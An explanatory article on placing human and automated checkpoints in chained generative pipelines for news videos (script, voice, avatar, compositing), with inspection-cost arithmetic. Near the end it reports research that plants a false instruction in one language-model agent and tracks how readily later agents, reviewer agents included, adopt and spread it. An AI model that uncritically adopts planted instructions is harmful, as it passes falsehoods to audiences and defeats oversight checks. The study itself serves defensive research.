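# Where to Place Editorial Checkpoints in Chains of Generative Models

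## How a chained generation pipeline works and what a checkpoint does

Chains of generative models now produce many short videos, podcasts and news bulletins. In such a chain, called a pipeline, each model's output is the next one's input. The steps are called stages, and the standard four are script, voice, avatar and compositing. A language model writes the script, a speech model reads it aloud, and another model animates a presenter's face to match the speech. In compositing, a program joins the voice, presenter, footage, captions and graphics into the finished video.

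A checkpoint is a point in the chain where work stops until a person or program approves, corrects or rejects it. A traditional newsroom gets some checking without planning for it, because a newsreader who finds an odd number in the script can stop and ask about it. Models in a chain mostly lack the material they would need to do the same, so publishers have to decide where to put the checks. Some publishers release the output without anyone having reviewed it.

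Research systems already follow this pattern closely. *Presenting a Paper is an Art* (2025) describes a tool for academic talks that turns a narration script into speech, uses the speech to animate a face, and lays the face over a background. *PaperTok* (Cristobal, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns research papers into 45-second videos with a script, a voice, generated clips and captions but no presenter. Both tools serve academics, so their error rates may not hold in newsrooms, although the mechanics carry over well enough.

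### One bulletin, stage by stage

In an invented example, a regional news site wants to turn a 400-word agency report into a one-minute video with about 150 spoken words. According to the report, health board chair Ailsa Buccleuch announced on Monday that the board will close 14 hospital beds, and police have charged a former finance manager, Tom Reid, with fraud.

The script stage takes in the agency report and some instructions about length and tone. It produces the 150-word script, usually split into scenes, often with a description of the picture that should go with each. This is normally the only stage that receives the source. The model cannot check the report against the world, so if the agency miscounted the beds, the input may not show the error. In some designs, even the model that writes the spoken text doesn't receive the source. *Paper2Video* (Zhu, Lin and Shou, 2025) describes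 a system called PaperTalker, in which one model writes slides from a research paper and a second model writes the spoken text from images of those slides, without receiving the paper itself.

The voice stage takes in the script and a sample or description of a voice, and produces a recording. It has no source to check facts against, so it will read out "fourteen beds" as readily as "forty beds". It often lacks a pronunciation guide too. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) gives the examples of "Polish" read as "polish", and of Buccleuch, a name that is hard to pronounce from its spelling (roughly "buh-CLOO"). Speech models systematically mispronounce rarer proper nouns, especially non-English ones, which *SonoEdit* (2026) attributes to their scarcity in mostly English training data. Speech models can also misread figures. In *CN-NewsTTS Bench*, Luo (2026)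 tested seven products on Chinese news text full of scores, ranges and units, where a product can keep the written string intact and still change the spoken meaning. The best product read 88% of the test items correctly.

The avatar stage takes the recording and a portrait and produces a clip of a face speaking. In PaperTalker, these are the only inputs. The model receives neither the text nor its source, so it will animate a false sentence as smoothly as a true one.

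Compositing is the first stage that brings together the presenter clip, voice, footage, stills and captions, and it is also the stage furthest from the agency report. It often involves no generative model. PaperTok uses FFmpeg, an ordinary video-processing program, to attach the voice to each silent clip, print the script on screen and join the clips in order. FFmpeg has no information about who appears in a photograph.

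### Inherited, introduced and combination errors

If the script model writes "forty beds" when the agency report gives a different number, the voice reads "forty", the avatar's lips form it and the caption prints it. From the voice stage onward this is an inherited error, one made at an earlier stage and carried forward by stages that worked correctly. It is hard to catch late because the script, audio, video and caption all agree. A program that compares a transcript of the recording with the script will find a perfect match, so someone has to check the number against the agency report.

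Now suppose the script is right and the voice says "BUCK-lutch". That is an introduced error, made at the stage in question although its input was sound. No amount of care over the script will catch it, since at that point it does not exist yet. *SP-MCQA* (2025), a test of how intelligible synthetic speech is, records a model turning "Alabama" into something like "Alala", and argues that conventional speech metrics are a poor guide to whether the key information came through. (The two labels depend on the stage one is looking at. The wrong figure was an introduced error when the script model wrote it.)

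A combination error is a false or harmful meaning that arises only when acceptable parts are combined. For example, the compositing stage might put the caption "Tom Reid, charged with fraud" over a photograph of Ailsa Buccleuch. The caption is true and the photograph is genuine, so an editor could correctly approve each one separately, but the bulletin would still accuse the wrong person of a crime. *Unveiling Covert Toxicity in Multimodal Data via Toxicity Association Graphs* (2026) studies the same problem in pairs of images and text that seem harmless until they are combined. Cristobal and colleagues encountered a milder version when they had 18 researchers make videos of their own papers. Most of the generated clips were acceptable individually, but they differed in style and mood, and one researcher called the combined result "sloppy".

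A bulletin can also go wrong when every fact in it is correct. If the script spends fifty seconds on the fraud charge and ten on the beds because its instructions asked for an opening that grabs attention, the site has published something it did not intend. This is misalignment, a departure from what the publisher intended or permits, such as slant or abuse. Catching it requires comparing the bulletin with the publisher's rules instead of the source.

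It is not always clear whether a departure from the source counts as misalignment. In the PaperTok study, 16 of the 18 researchers kept a generated script unchanged, and accuracy was their most common reason for choosing it. Yet nine of the 18 felt that the tool had oversimplified their work, so at least seven kept a script unchanged despite feeling this way. The researchers generally accepted the simplification as a trade-off for a short video, and a departure that the publisher accepts is hard to call misalignment. A newspaper's lawyer might be less willing to accept the same loss of detail in a crime report.

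### Kinds of checkpoint

Back to the news site. Suppose it makes 100 bulletins a day and pays one editor for five hours of checking.

Under full human review, she has three minutes for each bulletin, enough to check 150 words against a short agency report or watch the finished one-minute video twice, but probably not both. If she reviews a sample of ten, she has half an hour for each and gets some idea of how often the pipeline fails, but the other ninety go out unreviewed. A program can also flag bulletins for her to review. This lets her focus on those where problems seem likely, but she won't see errors in bulletins the program fails to flag.

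An automated check can run on all 100 and takes almost none of her time, but it finds only differences from the reference it is given. Luo's benchmark is a reasonable model for such a check at the voice stage. Three speech recognisers transcribe the audio, and a scoring program looks for the correct reading of each difficult item. A newsroom could check names and figures in a similar way.

The automated checks inside published generators mostly concern form. PaperTok has its language model review its own script for coherence, conversational tone, abrupt endings and leftover jargon, but not for agreement with the paper. *VideoAgent* (2026) includes a news-summary module with a second agent, called a "judger", whose task is structural formatting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MAViS*, went furthest, putting automated reviewers at every stage of a system for fictional stories. The script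 alone must pass three, for structure, content and style, but the content reviewer's guide is about how much a single shot should contain. Publishers should therefore ask what is checked when a product is said to review its own scripts.

Correction after publication comes last, when someone complains and the site replaces the video or takes it down. Strictly speaking, this isn't a checkpoint, because it doesn't stop the pipeline. It reduces how long an error stays online but doesn't help people who have already watched the video.

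A guardrail limits a model's output through an instruction or automatic filter rather than a person's review. For example, PaperTok's prompt includes an instruction to turn flat claims in the opening line into questions, so "AI causes X" becomes "Could AI cause X?" This is a sensible hedge in a research video but would read as insinuation in a bulletin about a fraud charge, so a guardrail written for one kind of programme may need rewriting for another.

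### How to judge a checkpoint

Suppose the day's 100 bulletins contain ten errors and the editor finds seven. Her catch rate, the share of errors present that a checkpoint finds, is 70%. The three she misses become escaped errors if they reach the audience. If she also rejects five bulletins that had nothing wrong with them, those are false alarms. Catch rate and false alarms should be reported together, because an editor who rejected everything would have a catch rate of 100%. The site cannot calculate her catch rate from her corrections alone, since it also needs to know how many errors she missed. Experimenters solve this by planting a known number of errors and counting how many the editor finds.

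Rework cost is the work needed to redo the stages affected by an error that someone caught. Correcting a wrong figure takes a few keystrokes if someone catches it in the script, but if they catch it in the finished video, it also requires a new recording, a new presenter clip and a new assembly. PaperTok, for example, measures the length of each voice recording and then requests a clip of that length, so rewording a sentence can make the old clip the wrong length.

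Zhu and colleagues reported that their system needed about 16 minutes to make an academic talk without a presenter and 48 minutes with one. When it rendered the presenter's clips one after another instead of in parallel, the total rose to 287 minutes. At those speeds, a script error takes far less time to fix before the avatar stage than after it, although a system that renders slide by slide only has to redo the affected slide. Rendering is getting faster, however. *Speed by Simplicity* (2026) reports an open model that makes a five-second, low-resolution clip with sound in two seconds on a single processor. If that continues, the editor's second review may become the slowest part of rework.

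### When one model makes both sound and picture

Over the last two years, joint audio-video models have begun to blur the four stages by producing speech and picture together in one run. Developers want this because sound and picture in a chain cannot shape each other during generation, as *MOVA* (2026) explains. In *MAVIN*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) add that chains accumulate errors between sound and picture and synchronize them poorly.

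Commercial joint models still make only short clips. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash makes clips of up to 15 seconds (Oberoi, 2026, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). MAGI-2, which the Chinese laboratory Sand.ai released on November 24, 2026, makes up to 30 seconds of video with dialogue, effects and music in the same pass (Faisal, 2026, *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound*). The one-minute bulletin would take two runs of MAGI-2 or four of Google's model, so it would still need a form of compositing to join the clips. That step may soon become unnecessary, since *Encore* (2026) describes a research system that generates synchronized video with speech at any length. Scripting seems more likely to remain a separate step, since even MAVIN, which makes voice and picture jointly, has a separate group of language-model agents write the script first.

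A joint model removes the boundary between voice and avatar. In a chain, the editor can listen to the recording before the avatar model starts work. A joint model produces no separate recording, so she first hears "Buccleuch" in the finished clip. This matters because the speech is unreliable. The model in *Speed by Simplicity* had a word error rate of 14.6%, the lowest among the leading open models in its comparison. At that rate, a 150-word bulletin would contain about 22 wrong words, though word error rates usually include some mistakes by the program that transcribes the speech.

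Repairs also change, because without a way to edit the speech in a finished clip, correcting one spoken name means generating the picture again. Google held back that kind of editing for further testing when it launched its first Omni model, according to its *Introducing Gemini Omni*. Even where editing works, the editor has to watch the repaired clip again, because a local repair can disturb the video's consistency elsewhere, as Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness*.

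Joint generation also takes over the part of compositing that matches voices to faces. *Découpage* (2026) points out that coordinating sound and picture closely does not by itself determine when speech should animate a visible face. If the presenter talks over footage of Buccleuch, a joint model could move Buccleuch's lips to the presenter's words. This combination error would occur within a single stage, so an editor would have had no chance to inspect the parts before they were combined.

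Separate stages are still in use, partly because professionals want the control. ByteDance Seed's *Introducing Seed Audio 1.5* (2026) announced an audio model that makes up to six minutes of audio per run and can deliver voices and sound effects as separate tracks. *AVBench* (2026) finds that joint models improve overall coherence but bring new difficulties with fine control, identity and lip movements when several people talk. A newsroom that wants to hear the voice before it renders the face can still buy tools that allow it. One that chooses a joint model can still check the script before generation and the video afterward.

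In either case the editor has three minutes per bulletin. She could spend them all on the script, where the wrong figure is easy to fix but the wrong photograph has not yet appeared. She could spend them all on the finished video, which contains both errors but is the most steps removed from the agency report. Or she could divide the time between stages. If reviewers have a fixed amount of time, at which stage or stages should they spend it?

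## What inspection theory says about where to check

Factories had to decide where to place checks long before newsrooms did. A part passes through a line of machines, any of which can spoil it, and the manager has to decide after which machines to pay for an inspection. Researchers have studied this problem, called inspection allocation, since the 1960s. Their models describe manufactured parts, so the results apply to a video pipeline only where the models' assumptions hold.

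### How errors add up along the chain

If each of a pipeline's n stages gets its work right with probability p, the chance that all of them do is p^n. For four stages at 95% each, that is 0.95^4, or about 81%, so about 19 of the news site's 100 daily bulletins would contain at least one error.

Anyone who uses the formula this way assumes that errors are independent, that no later stage corrects them and that they all do equal harm.

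Independence means that a bulletin with a script error is no more likely than any other to have a voice error. In practice errors may cluster, for instance because a report full of foreign names is hard for both the script model and the speech model. Of the 100 bulletins, 95 would come out clean if all four stages failed on the same five, and 80 would if no two stages failed on the same bulletin, so the 81% is close to the worst case. Raviv (2012), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Maximizing the Expected Profit*, avoids the problem by defining each machine's success rate as its rate on items that arrived without defects. The product of those rates is correct whether or not the failures are independent. A publisher can do the same by measuring the voice stage only on scripts that someone has already found correct.

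The formula would be too pessimistic if later steps corrected earlier errors. For example, a chain that rewrites its own text might drop a wrong figure. How often this happens has to be measured by experiment, which the next section covers.

The assumption of equal harm is the hardest to defend. The formula counts a mispronounced "Buccleuch" and a fraud caption under the wrong face as one error each. In software, for example, about 0.3% of the defects in nine large IBM products caused about 90% of the downtime, according to an analysis cited in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001).

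Even if all three assumptions held, p^n would not show where to place a checkpoint, because making any one of the four stages perfect raises the share of clean bulletins to the same level, about 86%. Position matters only when someone has to pay for checking and rework.

In Raviv's model, faulty items go back to the start of the stretch of line that the inspector covers to be redone, and they can fail again. On average an item goes through the stretch 1/q times, where q is the chance of getting through it without a fault. With one perfect inspector at the end of the four-stage pipeline, each bulletin would need 1/0.81, or about 1.23, full runs. With a perfect inspector after every stage, each stage would run about 1.05 times. The single late check requires 23% extra generation instead of 5%, but it saves about three inspections per bulletin. Which plan is cheaper depends on how the cost of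 generation compares with the cost of inspection.

### Why the cheapest plan is often all or nothing

Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, vary both where inspection takes place on the line and what share of items is inspected at each point. They prove that the total cost of inspection and scrap is lowest at an extreme point. Trippi (1968), in the MIT master's thesis *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning*, explains that this means the cheapest plan is to inspect either every item or none at each possible inspection point.

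Suppose the site reviews some share of its scripts. Each script it reviews adds a fixed cost for the editor's time, and each script it doesn't review adds a fixed expected loss from errors. The total cost is therefore a straight line as the share goes from 0% to 100%, so it is lowest at one of those ends. With several possible checkpoints, the same holds for each one while the others stay fixed, so no plan with partial checks can cost less than the best plan in which each checkpoint reviews everything or nothing.

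A four-stage pipeline has a possible checkpoint after each stage, which makes 16 plans, few enough to compare in a spreadsheet. A factory line with 20 stages has over a million. Trippi treated the larger cases as a route-finding problem. Each possible inspection point is a stop, the distance between two stops is the cost of inspecting at the second when the last inspection was at the first, and the cheapest plan is the shortest route from one end of the line to the other.

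Lindsay and Bishop assumed that the factory throws defective items away. In *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* (1966), White showed that the same all-or-nothing result holds, under certain conditions, when the factory replaces bad items with good ones. Replacement is closer to what happens in a newsroom, which would normally correct a bad script and carry on.

Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding (2006) classified 58 papers on inspection strategy in *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies*, which continues from Raz's 1986 survey. In the basic trade-off they describe, inspecting only finished products keeps inspection costs low, but each rejection wastes everything spent on the product. Inspecting partly finished products raises inspection costs but reduces the loss from each rejection. Early checks are also often better for finding the cause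 of an error. An editor who hears "forty beds" in a finished video still has to work out whether the script model wrote it or the speech model misread "fourteen".

Mandroli and colleagues also point out that the models don't distinguish between human and automated inspectors. The models represent each inspector only by a price and a pair of error rates, so the same arithmetic applies to both an editor and a program that compares transcripts.

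Two of the assumptions that Mandroli and colleagues list as common to this work fit news badly. The first is that every item is either good or defective, whereas slant comes in degrees. The second is that customers judge quality perfectly. Someone who buys a broken kettle notices and returns it, and in many of the models the cost of an escaped defect comes from such returns. But someone who hears that a health board is closing forty beds has no way of knowing that the real number is fourteen. A publisher who counted only complaints would put the cost of a plausible wrong figure near zero, and would then conclude that it should stop checking figures. For the models to be useful here, the cost of an escaped error has to include harm to people who never notice it.

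Some checks also become impossible as work proceeds. Trippi gives the example of an assembly that an inspector can test easily until its outer casing goes on. Joint audio-video models similarly rule out a separate check of the voice.

### Deming's rule

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a rule in *Out of the Crisis* for choosing between inspecting all parts and inspecting none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) sets out the costs behind it. Let p be the share of incoming parts that are defective, k1 the cost of inspecting one part, k2 the cost of repairing the final product when a bad part gets into it, and k the cost of finding a replacement part.

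If the factory inspects everything, it pays k1 for every part and k for each bad one, which comes to k1 + pk per part. If it inspects nothing, it pays both the repair and the replacement for each bad part, or p(k2 + k). Inspection is cheaper when

k1 + pk < p(k2 + k).

The replacement cost pk cancels from both sides, which leaves k1 < p × k2. The rule is therefore to inspect everything when p is greater than k1/k2 and nothing when p is smaller.

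One of Deming's examples is a television maker that paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so testing broke even at a defect rate of 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were bad, yet the company tested all 60 in each set, which wasted nearly $18 per television. At a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the break-even rate was one in 2,000. The actual error rate was one in 1,000, so it was worth checking every transaction.

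The rule in this form holds only if the inspector finds every defect. An inspector who finds a share c of the defects prevents only that share of the losses, so the condition becomes p > k1/(c × k2). The rule also requires a final test that stops every faulty product from leaving the factory. No newsroom has such a test, so for a publisher k2 must represent the cost of an escaped error, or a mix of the costs of escaped errors and late repairs if there is a later check.

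The defect rate must also be stable. As SPC for Excel stresses, Deming's "no inspection" still includes enough checking to know that the supplier's process hasn't changed. Papadakis, a manufacturing quality supervisor, compared the rule with several factory cases and found that practice agreed with it, and that full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. Deming hoped that factories would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting, but in several of the cases this hadn't happened after a long time, and full inspection had to continue indefinitely. It may be even harder to stop inspecting generative pipelines, because a supplier can replace a speech model overnight and change the error rate.

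Sampling is good for noticing such a change but does little to protect the audience. Michel Baudin's *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017) describes a supplier with three bad parts in the last million. Without inspection, a delivery of 1,000 parts has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects. Inspecting 260 of the parts raises this only to 99.7%. But a single bad part in the sample is strong evidence that the supplier's process has changed, and Baudin would respond by inspecting every part until the supplier solved the problem. Similarly, an editor who samples ten bulletins a day may learn by noon that the new voice can't read percentages.

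Baudin calls Deming's formula "logically unimpeachable" but adds that the cost of accepting a defective item is hard to quantify, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation. One way round this is to calculate how much an undetected error would have to cost to justify the expense of a check.

### A worked example with two checks

The following figures are invented. A site makes short videos. The script stage adds an average of 0.10 errors to each video, and the later stages together add an average of 0.08. The site can review the script, the finished video or both.

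A script review costs $0.50 and catches 80% of the script errors. Correcting a script costs nothing. A final review costs $1.50 and catches 70% of the errors introduced after the script, but only 60% of the script errors that reach it, because inherited errors are harder to catch late. Each error caught at the end costs $3.50 in rework. Each error that escapes costs $50.

With no check, all 0.18 errors escape, and 0.18 × $50 is $9.00 per video.

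With the script check alone, 0.02 script errors get past the editor and 0.08 later errors appear after she has finished. The site pays $0.50 for the review and 0.10 × $50 = $5.00 for the escapes, a total of $5.50.

With the final check alone, the editor catches 0.06 script errors and 0.056 later ones. Fixing those 0.116 errors costs $0.41. The editor misses the other 0.064, which cost $3.20. The review itself costs $1.50, so the total is $5.11.

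With both reviews, 0.02 script errors reach the final review, which catches 0.012 of them along with 0.056 later errors. Redoing the work to fix these costs $0.24, the 0.032 errors that escape cost $1.60, and the two reviews cost $2.00, for a total of $3.84.

| Plan | Reviewing | Redoing | Escaped errors | Total per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $0.00 | $0.00 | $9.00 | $9.00 |
| Script check | $0.50 | $0.00 | $5.00 | $5.50 |
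| Final check | $1.50 | $0.41 | $3.20 | $5.11 |
| Both | $2.00 | $0.24 | $1.60 | $3.84 |

The $50 cost of an escaped error is the least certain number in the example, so it is useful to work out at what cost each review pays for itself. Script review prevents 0.08 escapes for $0.50, so it pays for itself if an escaped error costs more than $0.50/0.08, or $6.25. Adding a final review costs $1.50 plus $0.24 for redoing work and prevents another 0.068 escapes, so it pays for itself above about $25.60. Checking nothing is cheapest below $6.25, checking only scripts is cheapest between the two figures, and doing both is cheapest above $25.60. The final check alone is never the cheapest of the four plans.

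With these thresholds, a site could treat different kinds of video differently and still follow the all-or-nothing rule. A wrong temperature in a weather clip might do less than $6.25 of harm, while a false accusation in a crime report could cost thousands of dollars. The site could then check no weather clips and every crime report twice, which is a better use of the editor's time than checking half of each kind.

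Deming's rule, adjusted for the catch rate, implies that script review as the only check saves money if the script model's error rate is above $0.50/(0.80 × $50), or one error in 80 scripts. Baudin uses a formula of Laplace's to estimate an error rate from a run of clean items. Someone who starts with no idea of the error rate and then sees L items in a row without a fault should put the chance of a fault in the next one at 1/(L + 2). The editor would therefore need 79 clean scripts in a row to put the chance below one in 80. But an editor who misses a fifth of the errors can't be sure that all 79 were clean.

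### How easily the ranking changes

The final check is 39 cents cheaper than the script check in this example, but small changes in the assumptions can reverse that. If the later stages introduce 0.04 errors per video instead of 0.08 and nothing else changes, the script check costs $0.50 plus 0.06 × $50 for escaped errors, or $3.50. The final check costs $1.50, plus $0.31 for redoing, plus 0.052 × $50 for escaped errors, or $4.41, so the script check is now 91 cents cheaper. At the original error rate, the script check also becomes cheaper if redoing an error costs more than about $6.90, or if an escaped error costs less than about $39.

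Choosing between the two single checks therefore requires measuring where the errors arise. A publisher with a good speech model and an error-prone script model should expect a different answer from one with the opposite problem. Doing both checks is safer, and with the improved later stages it costs $3.14, still less than either check alone.

Trippi noticed something similar in his factory model, where putting the inspection points in the wrong places had relatively little effect on total quality cost. In the video example, either single check saves at least $3.50 compared with no check, and choosing the better of the two saves another 39 cents. A site with no review gains far more from adding a check than from finding the best place for it.

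### When the editor has only five hours

The example so far assumes the site can buy as much reviewing as it likes. But the editor in the previous section has five hours for 100 bulletins, and the all-or-nothing rule does not hold under a fixed limit like this. White's 1969 paper, *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort*, has separate models for factories with limited and unlimited inspection effort.

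At $30 an hour, the example's prices cover one minute of checking per script and three minutes per finished video. One minute is tight for 150 words, so suppose a program has already marked the names and figures for her. Her five hours are exactly enough to give all 100 finished videos a three-minute final review. The site has already paid for her day, so the only costs that count are those of redoing work and of escaped errors, which would total about $361 for the 100 bulletins.

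She can do better by starting with the scripts. Script review saves $4.00 a minute. Once she has read the script, a three-minute final review saves $3.16, or about $1.05 a minute. So she should read all 100 scripts, which takes 100 minutes, and spend the remaining time on final reviews of 66 videos. Redoing and escapes then cost about $291, which is $70 less than under the first plan for the same day's work.

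When reviewing time could be bought by the minute, the final check was the better single check. When the minutes are fixed, script review comes first because it is more effective per minute, and the final review gets whatever time is left. It would make sense to choose the 66 videos by how much damage an error in each could do. The calculation assumes that she is as alert for the last video as for the first, and later sections cover the evidence on that.

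### What changes when inspectors make mistakes

Much of the theory of factory inspection assumes that inspectors never err. Of the 58 papers that Mandroli and colleagues classified, 32 make this assumption, and only 19 allow for both missed defects and false alarms.

Eppen and Hurst (1974), in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, were among the first to drop this assumption. They found that the best policy at each stage usually still has a simple form, with one region where inspecting is worthwhile and another where it isn't, but they showed that this doesn't always hold. A newsroom with fallible reviewers can use a single threshold like Deming's as a good first guess, and should then compare the costs of the actual plans, as in the table above.

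Ballou and Pazer (1982), in *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy*, modelled inspectors with a constant error rate and inspectors whose performance varied. Under some conditions, the constant error rate significantly affected the best number and placement of inspection points. Variation in performance had little effect.

The video example shows both findings. If the script reviewer caught 50% of script errors instead of 80%, the script check alone would cost $7.00, much more than the final check. At 90%, it would cost $5.00, less than the final check. But a reviewer who alternated between 70% and 90% would cost the same over time as one who always caught 80%, because the losses on bad days and the savings on good days would cancel out. A publisher deciding where to place a checkpoint should therefore find out its reviewers' average catch rate, and can worry less about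 daily variation.

Inspectors' mistakes are also the reason to check the same thing twice. In the example, 20% of script errors get past the first review and 40% of those get past the second, so 8% escape both. This assumes that the second review is independent of the first. If the same editor does both and overlooks the same script errors each time, the cost of doing both checks rises from $3.84 to $4.40. That is still the cheapest plan, but it loses more than a third of the benefit of adding script review to the final check. Boehm and Basili raise the same doubt about software, where a company that pays for several quality methods may be paying to remove the same defects more than once. They also report that peer reviews, analysis tools and testing catch different kinds of defect, which is an argument for using a different kind of check the second time.

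The example leaves out false alarms. At the script stage they would cost little, since the editor only has to reread the sentence. At the final review, each one could cost $3.50 for redoing an error-free video. If about 83% of videos reach the final review without an error, the final check would lose its 39-cent advantage over the script check once the editor wrongly rejected about 14% of those error-free videos. An automated checker that flags every unfamiliar name could easily reach that rate, so it may do better on scripts than on finished videos.

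### Whether early fixes are always cheaper

People who argue for checking the script often add that mistakes cost more to fix the longer they stay in the work. The idea is famous in software engineering largely because of Barry Boehm, whose 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* contains a widely redrawn chart of the cost of fixing an error. The cost rises steeply from one phase of a project to the next, and for large projects it rises about a hundredfold before the customer receives the software.

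Boehm later became more cautious. In their 2001 list, he and Basili wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than fixing it during requirements and design, and explained that they had added "often" on purpose. The ratio was closer to 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems, and good design could lower it even for large critical systems by confining most fixes to small, separate modules.

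In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) found less evidence than they expected that delay makes issues harder to resolve. Nearly every citation they followed led back to Boehm's book or to related work. They found only nine sources with data from real projects, and the data for many of these were no longer available to them. Yet the software engineers they surveyed about 11 supposed laws of the field agreed most strongly that requirements errors are cheapest to fix early and most expensive to fix in production.

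They then tested the belief on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their working time to the minute and recorded the phases in which each defect arose and was removed. For each removal phase, the researchers divided the time spent by the number of defects removed. If delay made errors much harder to fix, a requirements error found in the system test should have taken many times longer to fix than one found in the requirements review.

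The median time was 13 minutes in the requirements review, 10 minutes in unit testing (testing small pieces of the program) and 24 minutes in the system test. Times varied so much between defects that these differences were not statistically significant. Design errors took 11 minutes in the design review and 13 in the system test. The only significant increase was for planning errors, which went from 8 minutes to 24 when they lasted until unit testing, a threefold increase that is far less than a hundredfold one.

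The study has limits, most of which its authors point out. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method that puts a lot of effort into early review and was developed by the employer of two of the four authors. Most of the teams and projects were small, and the analysis doesn't account for the severity of defects. Menzies and colleagues therefore claim only that the effect isn't universal, and they accept that it may still occur in very large or poorly run projects.

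Menzies and colleagues also had no data from after delivery, so their disagreement with Boehm is narrower than it looks. Boehm and Basili's ratios of 100 to 1 and 5 to 1 are for problems found after delivery. Menzies and colleagues contradict the steep rise before delivery in the older chart, but they have no evidence against a jump in cost at delivery.

A video is delivered when it is published. Fixing an error in the finished file before then takes some re-rendering and another review, but if the audience finds the error, the publisher has to issue a correction and may need legal help, and the error may already have done harm. A publisher can therefore expect the consequences of finding an error late to grow sharply at publication without expecting a similar jump between the script and the final cut.

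How much harder errors become to fix as publication approaches depends on the tools, as it seems to in software. Slides rendered one at a time are somewhat like the separate modules that Boehm and Basili recommend, but slides generated together by a joint model are not. Rendering speeds also vary too much for a single ratio of late to early repair effort to suit most publishers.

In the worked example, checking scripts saves money even if redoing a finished video is free. Adding script review to the final check saves $1.77 per video before paying for the review itself. Of that, $1.60 comes from catching errors that the final reviewer would have missed, and only 17 cents comes from fixing errors earlier. If redoing a finished video were free, the final check alone would cost $4.70 per video and both checks together would cost $3.60, so the site would still save $1.10 per video.

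## Experiments on how errors travel from one model to the next

The cost calculations so far and the formula p^n both assume that a wrong figure in the script stays wrong until a reviewer finds it. If later models corrected such errors, a site could check less than those calculations suggest. Researchers have tested whether they do, mainly with language models that pass text to one another, and the results conflict. None of the experiments includes a speech model or an animated presenter, so applying the results to a video pipeline requires some inference.

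### How readily a model accepts an error

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tracked one false statement through teams of agents, which are language models that each have a role in a shared task. They planted the statement, a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, in the first agent's instructions. Then they counted how many agents adopted it, meaning that their output stated the error or depended on it. Outputs that mentioned the notice only to reject it didn't count.

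They describe the spread with two parameters. The adoption parameter, β, is the chance that an agent adopts the error after receiving it from one other agent. The decay parameter, δ, is the rate at which agents drop an error they have adopted, for example because they correct themselves or an outside check contradicts it. Suppose an agent has a probability s of holding the error now, and the only agent that sends it messages certainly holds it. In the next round the probability is

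(1 − δ)s + β(1 − s).

The first part covers an agent that already had the error and kept it, and the second covers an agent that picks it up now. If several agents send messages, each has an independent chance of passing the error on, so with two senders and a β of 0.5, at least one would pass it on 75% of the time.

The researchers fitted this model to teams with different structures. For layered chains, in which agents hand work down a line, β was 0.920 and δ was 0.005. An agent therefore accepted an error from the agent before it about 92% of the time and dropped it in about one round in 200. When agents could also exchange messages sideways, β was 0.850 and δ was 0.020.

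A bulletin goes through its pipeline once, while these agents exchanged messages over several rounds, so the numbers are only a rough guide. If each handover passes on an error 92% of the time, an error in the first of four text stages has a 78% chance (0.92^3) of reaching the last. At 85% per handover, the chance is 61%.

Xie and colleagues also derive the condition βρ(A) > δ for a small error to grow. The matrix A records which agents send messages to which, and its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly messages can circulate among them. In a one-way chain nothing circulates, so ρ(A) is zero and the condition can't hold, however high β is. An error can still travel all the way down the chain, but it can't return to earlier agents and gain more support. Most video pipelines run one way, so their publishers should worry more about errors persisting than multiplying.

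The planted notice was hard to reject because it had the authority of an instruction and the later agents apparently had nothing that contradicted it. In five of the six agent systems tested, every agent adopted the notice, even though some of these systems included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent. This suggests that calling a model a reviewer does little good if it has nothing to check against. A wrong figure in a news script is hard to reject for much the same reason, since forty is a plausible number of beds and the later stages don't have the agency report.

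Where the error started also mattered. In two systems where a supervising agent directs several workers, an error planted in the supervisor had an infection rate of 100%. When it started with a worker, the rate was 9.7% in one system and 15.9% in the other. In a video pipeline, the script is in the supervisor's position because every later stage works from it.

Late corrections left more work to redo. The team had already produced about 1.0 rounds of work containing the error when the correction came at the second step, 2.9 when it came at the fourth, and 3.9 when it came at the sixth. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that teams become harder to correct over time. However, they measured the erroneous work produced before the correction, which would rise with delay even if every agent accepted the correction immediately. The result is therefore better evidence of how much work a late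 correction leaves to redo than of teams resisting correction.

### What the 17-fold figure measures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centrally coordinated agents by 4.4. The first figure does not mean that independent agents make seventeen times as many mistakes.

Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. In an independent team, agents work in parallel on the same task, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinating agent assigns the work and checks the results before combining them. A single agent has a factor of 1.0. Neither kind of team is a chain in which each model works on the previous one's output.

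The factor measures the extra computation caused by coordination failures, which the researchers estimated from records of the text the agents generated. They measure mistakes separately, dividing the share of tasks a team fails by the share a single agent fails, and put this ratio at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates suggest an even smaller difference between centralised teams and a single agent. A single agent succeeded on 46.6% of tasks, centralised teams on 46.3% and independent agents on 37.0%, so centralised teams failed about 1% more often than a single agent, and independent agents 18% more often. The amplification factor also didn't significantly predict team performance once the analysis accounted for other features of coordination (p = 0.658).

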